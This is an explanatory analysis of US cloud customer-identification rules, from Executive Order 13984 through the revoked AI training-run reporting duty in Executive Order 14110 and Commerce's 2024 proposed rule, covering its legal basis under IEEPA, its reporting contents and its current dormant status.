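# Using cloud customer identification rules, written against cyber abuse, to oversee AI training

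## What were customer identity rules for cloud servers designed to do?

Customer identity rules for cloud servers would require companies that rent out computing power to identify their foreign customers and keep records about them. The United States government has worked on such rules since 19 January 2021, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984 to counter foreign hackers who rent American servers. In October 2023, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 added a duty to report foreign customers who train large artificial intelligence (AI) models. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule from the Department of Commerce, combined the two duties. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, but the 2021 order remains in place.

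Its original purpose was tracing. Somebody had attacked an American target from a rented machine, and investigators wanted to know who had rented it.

### Renting a server

A customer can rent a computer in someone else's data centre through a website and, within minutes of entering payment details, log in over the internet and install almost any software. The industry calls this infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which means rented processing, storage or networking on which customers run software they choose. Web-based email is not IaaS, because the supplier chooses the software.

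A virtual private server, which is a share of one physical machine that behaves like a separate computer, costs a few dollars a month. Customers can rent the whole machine for more. The largest offerings are clusters of thousands of AI chips with fast links between them, which a customer may reserve for months at a cost of many millions of dollars. The definition in the White House's *Executive Order 13984* (2021) covers all of these, including free trials, and sets no minimum size. But the abuse that prompted the order mostly involves the cheaper services.

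Hackers, like other customers, use rented servers because they cost little and are available immediately. NSTAC, a committee of industry executives that advises the president on telecommunications and security, studied the problem at the White House's request. A draft of its *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023) describes attackers using rented machines to store stolen data, host malicious software and send commands to infected computers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* points out that traffic passing through a server in the United States looks domestic, which helps foreign attackers escape government surveillance.

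According to the Justice Department, the alleged administrator of 911 S5, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one person's control), ran it from about 150 dedicated servers and leased about 76 of them from US companies. The botnet included millions of infected home computers, and he sold other criminals the use of their internet addresses. Fortune (2024) reported that officials estimated 560,000 fraudulent unemployment claims came from such addresses and put the losses from fraud against relief programmes at more than $5.9 billion.

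Some criminals rent servers from hosts that specialize in serving them, rather than from ordinary hosting companies. Microsoft (2026) took legal action against RedVDS, a subscription service that rented disposable virtual computers to fraudsters for as little as $24 a month. In one month, Microsoft counted more than 2,600 of these machines, which together sent its customers an average of one million phishing messages a day.

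This abuse is hard to police because attackers can change servers quickly. According to NSTAC, an attacker can set up a server in minutes or hours, use it, take it down and start again with another provider. The server may no longer exist by the time anyone investigates. The attacker may have paid for the account normally, opened it with a stolen credit card or taken it over from a legitimate customer.

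A foreign reseller is a foreign person who opens an account with a US provider to resell its service. Most resellers are respectable businesses, and NSTAC notes that foreign ones account for a very small part of providers' sales. But some resellers ask new customers for hardly any identification, and criminals seek them out. The US provider then knows who the reseller is but not who is using the machine.

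### Executive Order 13984

The order relies on a national emergency that was almost six years old when the order was issued. President Barack Obama declared the emergency in April 2015, in the White House's *Blocking the Property of Certain Persons Engaging in Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2015), to freeze the American assets of people responsible for serious cyberattacks. It concerns attacks launched or directed from abroad, so the identity duty applies to foreign customers. Presidents have to renew such an emergency every year. President Trump extended it for another year from April 2026 in the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), which lists Order 13984 among the steps taken under it.

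A White House statement on the signing of the order described the abuse of US servers as a factor in every cyber incident of the previous four years, including the break-ins at the security firm FireEye and the software company SolarWinds, but it contained no figures to support this. Two years later, NSTAC still found the scale of the abuse poorly understood, and its members had seen no rigorous study of what different remedies would achieve. The order is easier to justify by how investigations work than by the number of attacks.

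Under section 1, Commerce had 180 days to propose regulations requiring US providers to verify the identity of any foreign person who obtains an account. It took three years. Providers would also have to keep records, and the White House specified what these must contain at a minimum:

- the customer's name, address and national identification number;
- the means and source of payment, down to the card number or the address of a cryptocurrency wallet;
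- an email address and telephone number;
- the internet addresses from which the customer reached or managed the account, with the date and time of each visit.

The law firm Steptoe thought the cloud rules were modeled on two kinds of banking rules. Know-your-customer (KYC) duties require a bank to establish who its customers are, and section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act allows restrictions on foreign banks and countries that pose a money-laundering risk.

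Section 1 also lets Commerce exempt a provider, a type of account or a type of customer from the identity rules, and Commerce may base the exemption on good security practice that deters abuse by other means. NSTAC lists measures that some companies already take, such as limiting how much computing a new customer can use until it has built up some trust, blocking the network port through which spam usually leaves, and refusing an applicant whose postal address and internet address are in different places. Identity checks were a means of keeping attackers off American servers, so a provider with a better means could, in principle, do without them.

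Section 2 goes beyond record-keeping by giving Commerce two "special measures", which are powers to forbid accounts or attach conditions to them. Before using either, Commerce must consult other departments and then make a finding of fact on reasonable grounds.

| What Commerce must find | What it may then restrict |
|---|---|
| A foreign country or territory has a significant number of people who offer US IaaS products that serve malicious cyber activity, or who obtain them directly for that use | Accounts of foreign persons located there |
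| A particular foreign person has an established pattern of offering or obtaining US IaaS products for such activity | Accounts that involve that person |

The country measure is the blunter of the two, since a blameless customer can lose an account because of where they live. Perhaps for this reason, the White House required Commerce to weigh several factors before using either measure. Before making a finding about a country, Commerce has to consider whether the United States has a legal assistance treaty with it and how well requests for information have worked in practice. For an individual, it has to consider how much legitimate business the person does and whether something milder would be enough. The choice of measure depends partly on the cost to American providers and the effect on investigations. Commerce cannot impose any special measure until 180 days after the identity rules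 are final.

Each of these findings depends on the meaning of "malicious cyber-enabled activities". The order defines these as activities not authorised under US law that seek to compromise or impair the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computers, networks or the information on them. The definition covers intrusions, data theft and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic until it fails.

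### From an attack to a name

NSTAC describes a simple attack to illustrate the role of the records. An attacker rents a server from an American hosting company to control malicious software, and emails an infected file to someone in the United States. When the victim opens the file, the software starts copying files from the victim's computer to the rented server.

Someone notices, and network records show that at 11:22 a.m. on 5 May 2023 the victim's computer sent about one gigabyte of data to a particular internet address. Public registers show that the hosting company holds that address. An outsider can get no further, because the address identifies a machine and only the hosting company's files connect that machine with a customer. The exact time matters because a provider may give the same address to somebody else soon after a customer leaves.

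Investigators now serve a legal demand, such as a subpoena or court order, which a company with a presence in the United States has to obey. The hosting company looks up the account that held the address at 11:22. It can produce the billing details, the addresses from which the customer logged in, and a list of any other servers on the account. That list may be the most urgent part, since those servers may be attacking other victims who do not know it yet.

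The records are meant "to facilitate law enforcement requests for such records", according to the Department of Commerce's draft regulatory text, which a database of AI policy lists as the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*.

Without such a rule, investigators can lose an attacker's trail at several points. The account may lead only to a throwaway email address and a stolen card, a problem that identity verification is meant to address. Companies told the Department of Commerce that they had no uniform practice on customer data, though they normally required an email address and a payment method. The attacker may also wipe the server and move elsewhere before the legal papers arrive, but record-keeping would leave investigators the provider's file on the account. If that file identifies the customer as a foreign reseller with no presence in the United States, investigators must go through the reseller's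 government, which according to NSTAC often takes longer than the attacker's whole operation. Commerce would be able to use the special measures against a reseller that keeps supplying attackers.

Tracing an attack can take more steps in practice. In the 911 S5 case, anyone who looked up the IP address behind a fraudulent unemployment claim would have found a household with an infected computer, and the rented servers were one step further back. Customers can also get past the checks with a false name, and NSTAC doubted that the checks would reduce abuse. Still, the design rests on four assumptions that hold for most cyberattacks.

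Nobody has a reason to open a cloud provider's customer identity file until somebody detects a harmful act. Officials took this so much for granted that the Department of Commerce's consultation before the rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), asked whether to enforce the duty to identify customers only after someone had traced an attack to a particular provider.

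After a theft, the victim knows what happened and perhaps which server was used, but not the name of the attacker, who has worked to stay anonymous. A verified identity lets the government prosecute, freeze assets or connect one attack with another. It would be much less useful if the customer had signed up openly under its own name.

The rules also assume a small account that its owner can afford to throw away. Someone who pays $24 a month loses almost nothing by abandoning a server, and an automated sign-up page gives the provider little chance to get to know the customer, so the provider needs a legal duty to ask who the customer is. A customer who wants thousands of AI chips for several months, by contrast, will usually have to negotiate a contract, and the provider will want to know who is going to pay.

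Finally, the provider can do its part without understanding the workload, meaning the software and data that the customer runs on the machine. NSTAC found that most IaaS providers have no access to the workload. They watch billing, patterns of use and complaints from outsiders instead. In the tracing example, the victim's records show that a crime took place, and the hosting company only has to supply facts about its customer.

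### Training runs and operations

Customers can use rented servers for many things, including training AI models. A modern AI model is essentially a very large collection of numbers called parameters. In a training run, the model uses computing power to learn from data. For a language model, the computer takes a piece of text, has the model predict what comes next, measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

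The size of a training run is the total number of operations in it, an operation being a single arithmetic step such as one addition or one multiplication. For the common kind of language model there is a handy estimate:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × pieces of text

The six is the approximate number of operations each parameter requires for each piece of text (a word or part of a word), with about two to make the prediction and about four to work out the adjustment. A model with one trillion parameters that learns from 17 trillion pieces of text therefore needs roughly 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), the figure in Executive Order 14110. If one rented AI chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a cluster of 25,000 performs 10^19 a second and needs 10^7 seconds, or nearly four months, to train the model.

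Regulators became interested in the number of operations used to train a model because they would like to know what a model can do before it exists, and nobody can measure that directly. A developer can estimate the number of operations in advance from the size of the model and the amount of data. The number also bears some relation to ability, because over the past decade developers have made models more capable largely by training bigger ones on more data, which takes more operations. A compute threshold, a number of operations above which a legal duty applies, relies on this relation. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes such a threshold as a proxy for a model's capabilities.

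The number of operations used to train a model is a loose proxy for its capability. Better data and training methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations, so a fixed number corresponds to more capable models over time. The count also doesn't show what a model is for. A run of 10^26 operations may produce a model for translation, drug research or breaking into computers, or one that can do all three.

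## How did reports on AI training come to rest on a cybersecurity emergency?

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, covered AI policy broadly, including jobs, civil rights and consumer protection. But cloud providers were to report foreign customers' training runs only for large models "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". The wording was probably this narrow because the law Biden used gave him power over foreign customers only under a declared emergency, and the emergency he relied on concerned foreign hacking.

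### Sections 4.2(c) and 4.2(d)

Both sections told the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations that would place duties on companies, but neither imposed any duty itself. Section 4.2(c), as printed in the Federal Register (2023), the government's official journal, opens with the president's finding that "additional steps must be taken" to deal with the emergency that President Obama declared in 2015. The steps were to include more record-keeping on foreign transactions and help with investigating transactions involving "foreign malicious cyber actors". This opening could have come from Order 13984, and AI appears only in the three numbered clauses that follow.

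Clause (i) gave Commerce 90 days to propose a rule requiring US providers to file a report with Commerce whenever a foreign person did business with them to train a model of the kind described (a "covered model"). Each report would have to at least identify the customer and disclose the training run, and Commerce could require more information.

Clause (i) would require much more than keeping a customer file, which a provider holds under Order 13984 until an investigator serves a legal demand, normally after an attack. The provider would have to report information about a customer without being asked, even if nobody suspected that customer of anything. Signing an ordinary commercial contract could be enough to trigger the duty.

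Clause (ii) dealt with foreign resellers. American regulators have little direct authority over them, so Biden regulated them through their US providers. A provider would have to forbid a reseller to supply its service unless the reseller reported every foreign customer that used the service to train a covered model. The provider would then have to pass those reports to Commerce. A reseller that refused to report would lose access to the service. If a company in Brazil trained a covered model on American servers rented from a reseller in Singapore, the reseller would report the company to the US provider, which would forward the report to Commerce.

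Clause (iii) required Commerce to define the central phrase by setting the "technical conditions" that make a model a covered one, and to revise them as necessary. Until it did so, an interim test would apply, based on computing power (10^26 operations, on a sufficiently powerful cluster) rather than hacking ability. A small model built to find software flaws would not have been covered under this test.

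In Section 4.2(d), Biden gave Commerce 180 days to propose rules requiring US providers to make their foreign resellers verify the identity of every foreign customer. The aim was to make customers who rent servers through resellers easier to trace. The section has nothing to do with AI, and the checks would apply whatever the customer wanted the server for.

Commerce had to specify which documents resellers must ask for and which records they must keep. The list of records is nearly the same as in Order 13984, but omits the national identification number. Commerce also had to limit third-party access to the data and avoid an undue burden on resellers. It could exempt a provider from the requirements for a particular reseller, for instance if that reseller followed good security practice. Biden had put a plain anti-hacking measure into an AI order, and it was later revoked with the rest of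 that order.

The AI order also relied on Order 13984 in smaller ways, adopting its definitions of a foreign person, an IaaS product, a provider and an account by cross-reference. In section 4.2(e), Biden authorized Commerce to use "all powers granted to the President" by the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) as needed to carry out these two sections.

### How the emergency power works

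IEEPA, a 1977 law, is best known as the basis for economic sanctions. To use it, a president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He may then block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The powers belong to the president, so a department can use them only if he delegates them. They must also serve the emergency he declared, so he could not use an emergency over hacking to regulate coffee imports.

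Biden might have declared a separate emergency over AI, but the hacking emergency was more convenient because President Trump had already applied it to cloud servers in 2021 and Commerce was already working on a rule. The department collected the 2024 comments on both orders in the docket it had opened in 2021. Reports on AI training could rest on this emergency only if they had some connection with hacking, which the phrase about malicious cyber-enabled activity supplies.

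The neighbouring section 4.2(a), on reports by AI developers themselves, supports this explanation. It relied on a different statute, the Defense Production Act, and so needed no link with hacking. Biden used a wider category there, the "dual-use foundation model", which he defined by its danger to security, the economy or public health. His examples were helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. The interim test for developers also set a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, but the test for cloud reports did not. A drafter who wanted to find dangerous AI of every kind would have had little reason to leave biology out, so the omission suggests that the drafter had to stay within the hacking emergency.

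Biden confirmed the legal link on the day he signed Order 14110. IEEPA requires presidents to report to Congress when they use it. In his letter to the Speaker of the House, published in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden presented sections 4.2(c) and (d) as a response to "this continuing national emergency and developments in associated technologies". Trump's administration made the same link in its March 2026 notice extending the emergency, which lists Order 14110 "in relevant part" among the steps presidents had taken against the threat (Federal Register, 2026).

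The reports certainly rested on the hacking emergency, but neither president explained the choice of words. The drafters may have written "could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity" to fit that emergency, but this is an inference, and the alternative is too strong for me to call the inference well supported.

Commerce gave the other explanation in the preamble to the proposed rule. It wrote that providers and resellers now rent out computing on a very large scale, and that foreign hackers could use it to train models that assist or automate their attacks. On this account, the phrase describes what officials feared. Both explanations could be true, since officials may have worried about AI hacking and also needed a legal basis. But the fear of hackers doesn't explain the interim test well. A department looking for hackers' models would be unlikely to start with the few largest training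 runs in the world and ignore what the models were for.

The phrase excludes few general-purpose models, because a model that writes good software is usually of some help to an attacker. It limits coverage of specialized models more. For example, a foreign customer could train a model to design pathogens, and the president's wording would not cover it unless the model could also help with a cyberattack.

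The Commerce Department's draft regulation, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), stretched the idea of malicious cyber activity. Its examples of what a covered model might aid include finding software flaws and choosing targets, but also generating disinformation. Yet the draft keeps the definition of malicious cyber activity from Order 13984, which concerns compromising or impairing computer systems, and a false news story need not do either.

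### Does IEEPA allow the rule?

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade association whose members include cloud providers, web hosts and domain-name companies, doubted the proposed rule's legal basis. Most of its comments concern cost and vague definitions, and its lawyers said that scrutinizing the legal foundations was not their main purpose, but they raised two objections under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA).

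One objection is that the rule would regulate dealings between Americans. IEEPA covers transactions in which a foreigner has an interest, and the coalition cited the Supreme Court's 1981 decision in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* on the limits of that power. A provider cannot tell which customers are foreign until it has checked all of them, so it would have to collect and keep information about Americans who rent servers from an American company. In the coalition's view, Congress gave the president no authority over such transactions.

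Commerce has a fair answer in its draft rule, which stops applying to an account once the provider has established that the customer and its beneficial owners (the individuals who control it or own at least a quarter of it) are all US persons. Providers must collect the detailed list of information only about foreign customers. They check Americans only to establish that they are American, and a power over foreign transactions would be of little use if the government could not ask companies to find out which transactions are foreign. Sanctions require a similar check, since a bank cannot refuse a blacklisted foreigner without looking at its customers' names.

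Still, the coalition is right about the facts. The draft calls for collecting identifying information from each potential customer and for "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claims to be a US person. A court would have to decide whether this sorting is a reasonable means of regulating foreigners or is itself a regulation of Americans.

The coalition's other objection relies on an exemption in IEEPA, which bars presidents from using the act to regulate, "directly or indirectly", the movement of information or informational materials across borders. Commerce planned to count proxy services, content delivery networks and domain name resolution as IaaS, and these services mainly move information. Identity checks would make it more expensive to serve foreigners, which the coalition considered an indirect regulation of what they send and receive.

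The answer depends on the service. Asking for a customer's name does not restrict what the customer may publish or read, and renting a processor is quite different from exchanging information. The objection is stronger against a rule on proxies, whose users may want only a private connection. Commerce could drop proxy services from its definition and keep everything that matters for training AI.

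Neither objection does much to weaken the legal case for the AI reports. A report under section 4.2(c) by definition concerns a transaction with a foreign person, and it covers the use of rented machines. IEEPA also expressly lets a president require records and reports on the foreign transactions it covers, before, during or after they take place. A stronger objection, which the coalition did not press, is that the reports may not deal with the declared emergency at all.

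A Japanese carmaker with no involvement in cyberattacks, past or planned, might rent American servers to train a very large model for its vehicles. The government could defend requiring a report on that training by arguing that it cannot judge which models would help hackers until it knows they exist, and that requiring a report is mild compared with freezing assets. This argument is plausible for a general-purpose model, but it gets weaker the further a model's purpose is from computer security, because almost any large computing project could then count as a cyber threat until someone showed otherwise.

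The coalition also had a procedural complaint, which does concern AI. Commerce planned to set the technical conditions for covered models in "interpretive rules", which an agency can publish without first asking for public comment. Interpretive rules are supposed to explain existing duties, but the coalition argued that these would create one, since providers could not tell from the draft which models they had to report.

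Commerce's best defence for setting the conditions without public comment is that the technology changes quickly. Biden had also told the department to revise the conditions as necessary, and the public could comment on the general definition. But Commerce described its future determination as binding, and nobody can arrive at a particular number of operations by interpreting the words "technical parameters of concern". The coalition seems to be right on this point, though Commerce could easily have fixed the problem by publishing the conditions as a proposal and waiting for comments.

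### From proposal to revocation

The 90 days that Biden allowed for the AI reports ended on Sunday 28 January 2024. The proposed rule appeared in the Federal Register the next morning and included the reseller checks of section 4.2(d), three months before they were due. Commerce had consulted on the overdue identity rules under Order 13984 in September 2021 and received 21 comments. Some commenters predicted that skilled attackers would evade any identity check. The AI deadline may have prompted Commerce to finally propose the older rules.

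The coalition filed its comment on 29 April 2024, the last day of the comment period, and asked Commerce to withdraw the whole proposal. Commerce had not issued a final rule when Biden left office nearly nine months later.

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 but left Order 13984 in place. A further order that month, printed in the Federal Register (2025), required officials to review all agency actions taken under the revoked order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any action found to conflict with the new administration's AI policy, according to the text in the legal database Counsel Stack. The proposed rule had never taken effect, so it had placed no duty on cloud providers that agencies could suspend.

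The revocation affected the parts of the proposal differently:

| Part of the proposed rule | Basis | Position since 20 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Providers verify their own foreign customers | Order 13984, section 1 | Authority intact |
| Special measures against foreign persons or countries | Order 13984, section 2 | Authority intact |
| Foreign resellers verify their customers | Order 14110, section 4.2(d) | Specific instruction gone |
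| Providers report foreign training runs | Order 14110, section 4.2(c) | Instruction and delegated powers gone |

Commerce might be able to keep some of the reseller checks, because Order 13984 refers to the identity of foreign "sub-lessees" as well as lessees, and a reseller's customer closely resembles a sub-lessee. The order provides no similar basis for the AI reports. It covers identities, records and restrictions on abusers, and contains no instruction to report what customers compute.

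The AI reports probably depended on Executive Order 14110, and so did not survive its revocation. Commerce attributed the reporting duty to section 4.2(c) of that order throughout the proposal's preamble, and named both Order 14110 and Order 13984 in the draft's statement of purpose. The line that sets out the proposal's legal authority cites Orders 13873 and 13984 but not 14110. (Order 13873, from 2019, concerns foreign technology in American communications networks and underlies the part of the regulations into which Commerce meant to insert the cloud rule.) That omission looks more like an oversight than a theory that the reports had some other legal basis.

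### Where the rule stands now

The emergency is still in effect. Biden used it to add new sanctions criteria four days before he left office (White House, *Taking Additional Steps With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, 2025), and Trump extended it in March 2025. That June, Trump amended the earlier cyber orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* describes these amendments as line-by-line edits that kept most of the text. One edit made explicit that the sanctions apply only to foreign persons. Trump extended the emergency again in March 2026 and told Congress that the threat persisted (Trump, 2026).

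The proposed rule's current status is harder to determine. In March 2025, AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, listed it as proposed but not finalized. Federal agencies announce their plans in the Unified Agenda, where this rule is RIN 0694-AJ35. The Department of Commerce's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations* covers the year to October 2026 and sorts rules by stage, from early planning to completion.

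*Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026), lists the department's trade-related entries as short-term, long-term, completed or withdrawn. The cloud rule appears under none of these headings, although the list includes other rules on technology from abroad, such as a long-term plan to address risky transactions involving data centres, and names seven withdrawn items. However, the list is a selection for importers and exporters, so the firm may have left out a rule about cloud customers.

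The Department of Commerce appears to have at least lowered the rule's priority. Its *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* lists the three most important actions for the 2026 financial year at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which proposed the rule. They concern exports of AI technology, copper tariffs and drones. The bureau also describes the sets of regulations it administers and its wider plans, but does not mention identifying cloud customers.

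On this evidence, the rule is best described as dormant. Commerce has not finalized it, and neither the law firm's list nor the department's priorities show that Commerce has withdrawn it or is working on it. Proposed rules do not expire, so Commerce could still finalize the identity checks using the comments it received by April 2024. To require the AI reports, it would need a new instruction from a president. A short executive order could provide that instruction without declaring another emergency, because the existing emergency over hacking runs until April 2027.

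## What would a cloud provider have had to report?

The Department of Commerce drafted the reporting requirement in section 7.308 of its proposed rule, before the requirement lost its legal basis in January 2025. The section set out when a provider would have to report a foreign customer's training run, how quickly, and what the report would have to contain. Commerce based much of the section on the identity rules, and the two are not always compatible.

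### Covered transactions

A US provider would have to file a report whenever it had "knowledge" of a covered transaction. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability of one. A transaction is covered if it is by, for or on behalf of a foreign person and results or could result in the training of a covered model. A second clause covers transactions that initially fall outside this definition but later meet it.

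Commerce's draft also defined "transaction" broadly, as any proposed or completed transfer of value. This covers investments and takeovers as well as ordinary rentals.

In the simplest case, a foreign company agrees to rent a US provider's machines to train a model that would meet the technical conditions. The transaction is covered even before training starts.

In another example, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in cloud credits, which the foreign company can spend on the investor's computing. If the investor has reason to believe the credits will be used to train a covered model, the investment is a covered transaction. Without this example, the investor might have argued that it had bought shares rather than sold computing.

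In the third example, a training run becomes reportable partway through. An American company agrees to train a model for a foreign client, to specifications that fall short of the technical conditions. After training starts, the company adjusts the procedure or learns something new about the model's capabilities, and now has reason to believe that the model will meet the conditions. So even after signing a contract, a company would have to keep considering whether the run was reportable.

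In the last example, an American company trains a model for a foreign client on equipment housed in a third company's building. The company doing the training has to report, but Commerce did not require the building's owner to do so.

The reporting duty falls on IaaS providers, but in the last two examples the American company does the training, and the client may never use the hardware itself. It is not obvious that such a contractor is an IaaS provider. A company that only rents out hardware would know far less about the model than the contractor, and would seldom gain the "new insights" that trigger the third example.

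The rules also conflict over American intermediaries. Suppose an American-owned firm rents servers to train a covered model for a client in Germany. Section 7.308 covers the rental because the training is on behalf of a foreign person. But the new regulations, including section 7.308, stop applying to an account once the provider has verified that the customer and its beneficial owners are all US persons. Commerce did not explain which provision would prevail.

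### Deadlines and resellers

A provider would have 15 calendar days to report, counted from the transaction or from the day it learned that a covered transaction had occurred. A very large training run takes months, so a report on a newly signed contract would normally reach Commerce before the run finished, and often before it began.

Foreign resellers would also have 15 days, but they would report to their US provider, which would have to file with Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. If a reseller signed a contract on 1 March and knew what it was for, the reseller would have to report by 16 March and the provider by 31 March. But if the reseller only learned on 10 April what its customer was training, it would have until 25 April to report, and the provider would already have missed its 31 March deadline through no fault of its own. Commerce is unlikely to have intended this, and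 could have corrected it in a final rule.

Commerce could then send follow-up questions about any activity or risk that raised national security concerns, not just hacking, and the provider would have 15 days to answer. If the provider discovered that a report had been wrong when filed, it would have 15 days to submit a correction. It would not have to correct an estimate that was accurate when filed, even if the customer later doubled the length of its run, and the draft provides no separate form for updates.

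A US provider could sell to a foreign reseller only if it had made all reasonable efforts to ensure that the reseller complied with section 7.308. On finding evidence of a breach, the provider would:

1. notify the reseller and ask for written confirmation and proof that it was complying or had put things right;
2. suspend the service if later evidence showed that the reseller had not done so;
3. resume the service only after receiving adequate assurances about the future.

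The identity rules are harsher, because a provider that knew a reseller had not fixed its faulty identity checks would have to end the relationship within 30 days. A suspension would still be serious, because it would cut off all the reseller's customers on that service, including those who had nothing to do with AI.

### Contents of the report

Commerce asked for much more than the minimum set by Order 14110. It copied the identity fields almost word for word from the customer identification program, the written procedures each provider would use to collect, verify and keep customers' identity data. These fields are largely the records listed in Order 13984, including the customer's name and the time of each login but not the national identification number. If the customer is a company, the provider would also have to report the names of the company's beneficial owners and the jurisdiction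 under whose laws the company is organized.

Commerce made a few changes for the training reports. It asked for the "ultimate" beneficial owner, and it asked where the training request originated instead of where the company would use the service from. But it kept fields that make little sense for training, such as login times. Investigators need these to match an account with an attack at a particular minute. A training run involves no such attack, and a developer's engineers might log in thousands of times during it.

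The other fields were new:

- the estimated number of operations in the training run;
- the expected start and completion dates;
- training practices, including the AI chips used;
- policies for storing the trained model's weights securely and controlling access to them;
- any cybersecurity or insider incident in the last four years that led to unauthorized access to model weights or source code, or to other damage of major concern.

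The line about chips, "the model of the primary AI used in the training run accelerators", is garbled. Accelerators are AI chips, so Commerce probably meant the model of chip. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024), a law firm's alert to its clients, repeats the wording almost unchanged.

Weights are the parameters a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. In the two security fields, Commerce therefore treated the customer as a possible victim of theft, whereas the identity fields come from rules that treat the customer as a possible attacker. Both concerns are reasonable, but the draft does not make clear whose policies and incidents it means. The weights would normally belong to the customer, so a provider would probably have to ask the customer about its security record and pass on the answer.

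Officials would learn from the initial report who was training a large model and when. The report would not cover the model's purpose, its training data or any test of its ability to hack, which is odd for a rule about models that could be used in malicious cyber activity. Officials would need to ask follow-up questions to find out whether the model was dangerous.

In the preamble, Commerce described the reportable information as the customer's details and the existence of the training run, and omitted most of the new fields. DWT's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024), another law firm's summary, gives this shorter list.

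| Part of the training duty | Inherited or added | Counterpart in the identity rules |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment data | Inherited | The same data, which the provider keeps on file |
| Control of foreign resellers through their US suppliers | Inherited, with suspension as the sanction | Termination within 30 days |
| Penalties | Inherited | The same |
| Reporting individual customers within 15 days | Added | Yearly certification of the provider's procedures |
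| Operations, dates and chips | Added | None |
| Protection of weights and past security incidents | Added | None |

### Exemptions, red flags and special measures

A provider could avoid the identity rules by setting up an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program, a set of measures to detect, prevent and limit malicious activity on its accounts. The provider would have to identify "red flags", such as suspicious identity documents, unusual account activity or a warning from a victim, and respond to them, for instance by contacting the customer, closing the account or notifying the police. Senior management would have to approve and oversee the program.

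Commerce would decide whether the program was good enough after consulting the Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the Director of National Intelligence. It would also consider how much the provider helped law enforcement and whether the provider had joined a consortium to share and analyze data on threats. An exempt provider would have to send yearly updates, and Commerce could revoke the exemption at any time.

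The Internet Infrastructure Coalition liked the idea of an exemption but doubted that anyone would use it. It pointed out that Commerce had set no timetable for decisions and no standard or appeal process for revocations, and that a provider can't look for suspicious identity documents without collecting identity documents. The last point is a little overstated, since some signs of abuse, such as a complaint from a victim, require no documents. But a company would take a risk by spending heavily on an exemption that Commerce might revoke.

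The exemption does not cover section 7.308, so a provider with an excellent deterrence program would still have to report training runs. This follows from the purpose of the two duties, because the government learns nothing about AI training from a provider's good security. The limit also has a legal basis, because Order 13984 allows exemptions only from the identity rules, and Order 14110 allows them only from the checks by foreign resellers.

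An exempt provider would not have to collect the standard identity information on its customers, but it would need that information as soon as a foreign customer trained a covered model. It would also stop filing the yearly certification, in which other providers would have to describe their tools for detecting training runs. One passage of the draft would also exempt it from Commerce's compliance assessments. The providers most likely to be exempted are large companies with established security teams, which also have enough chips for the largest runs. Commerce might therefore know the least about how these providers detect training, even though detection matters most there.

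In its draft, Commerce defined a red flag as a pattern, practice or activity that indicates possible malicious cyber activity. But in the preamble it asked the public what red flags, "if any", should create a presumption that a foreign person is training a model that meets the technical conditions. No such flag can exist under that definition, because training a model is not a sign of an attack. A foreign developer with genuine papers, a valid means of payment and a steady workload would set off none of the warnings in a deterrence program.

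Commerce could easily have fixed the definition. Saying what a provider should look for was harder, and the draft contains only the request for comment on that. The coalition proposed letting providers rely on customers' statements about whether their models met the conditions. This would cost little and would probably work for established companies that had no reason to lie. It would be much weaker against a customer who wanted to hide a training run, unless the provider also had to act on evidence that the statement was false.

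The third mismatch is that a report of a training run could not by itself justify banning or restricting an account under the special measures. Commerce would need grounds to conclude that a foreign person or country was involved in malicious cyber activity, and training a model does not compromise anyone's computer.

Commerce would have three weaker options. It could ask the provider follow-up questions. It could assess the compliance of a provider whose services a foreign person was likely to use to train a covered model, and then recommend remedies. Or it could review the transaction under an older set of regulations, which, according to Gibson Dunn, allow Commerce to block certain technology transactions involving "foreign adversaries".

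The second option may be stronger than it looks. The draft lets Commerce "recommend" remedies, but Gibson Dunn told its clients that Commerce could "require" them. The firm's reading goes beyond the text but is understandable, because ignoring a recommendation would give Commerce a reason to assess the provider again. The third option could end in a ban, but only after a separate review under rules written mainly to keep risky foreign technology out of American networks. Those rules probably would not cover a foreign company renting American chips, and they could not be used against a developer from a friendly country.

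### Costs and penalties

Commerce estimated that a training report would take a provider 20 minutes on average. It gave the same figure for identifying a customer, verifying the identity and keeping the record. Twenty minutes seems far too little to obtain an estimate of operations and details of four years of security incidents from a foreign customer, and then certify that the whole report is true, correct and complete, though it might be enough to type up information the provider already had.

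Commerce's estimates for the rule as a whole were very wide. It estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The lower figure covers a core group of cloud providers, and the higher one adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, most of which Commerce did not expect to be affected. The estimated total cost ranged from $270,672 to $171.7 million, with one-off costs spread over ten years.

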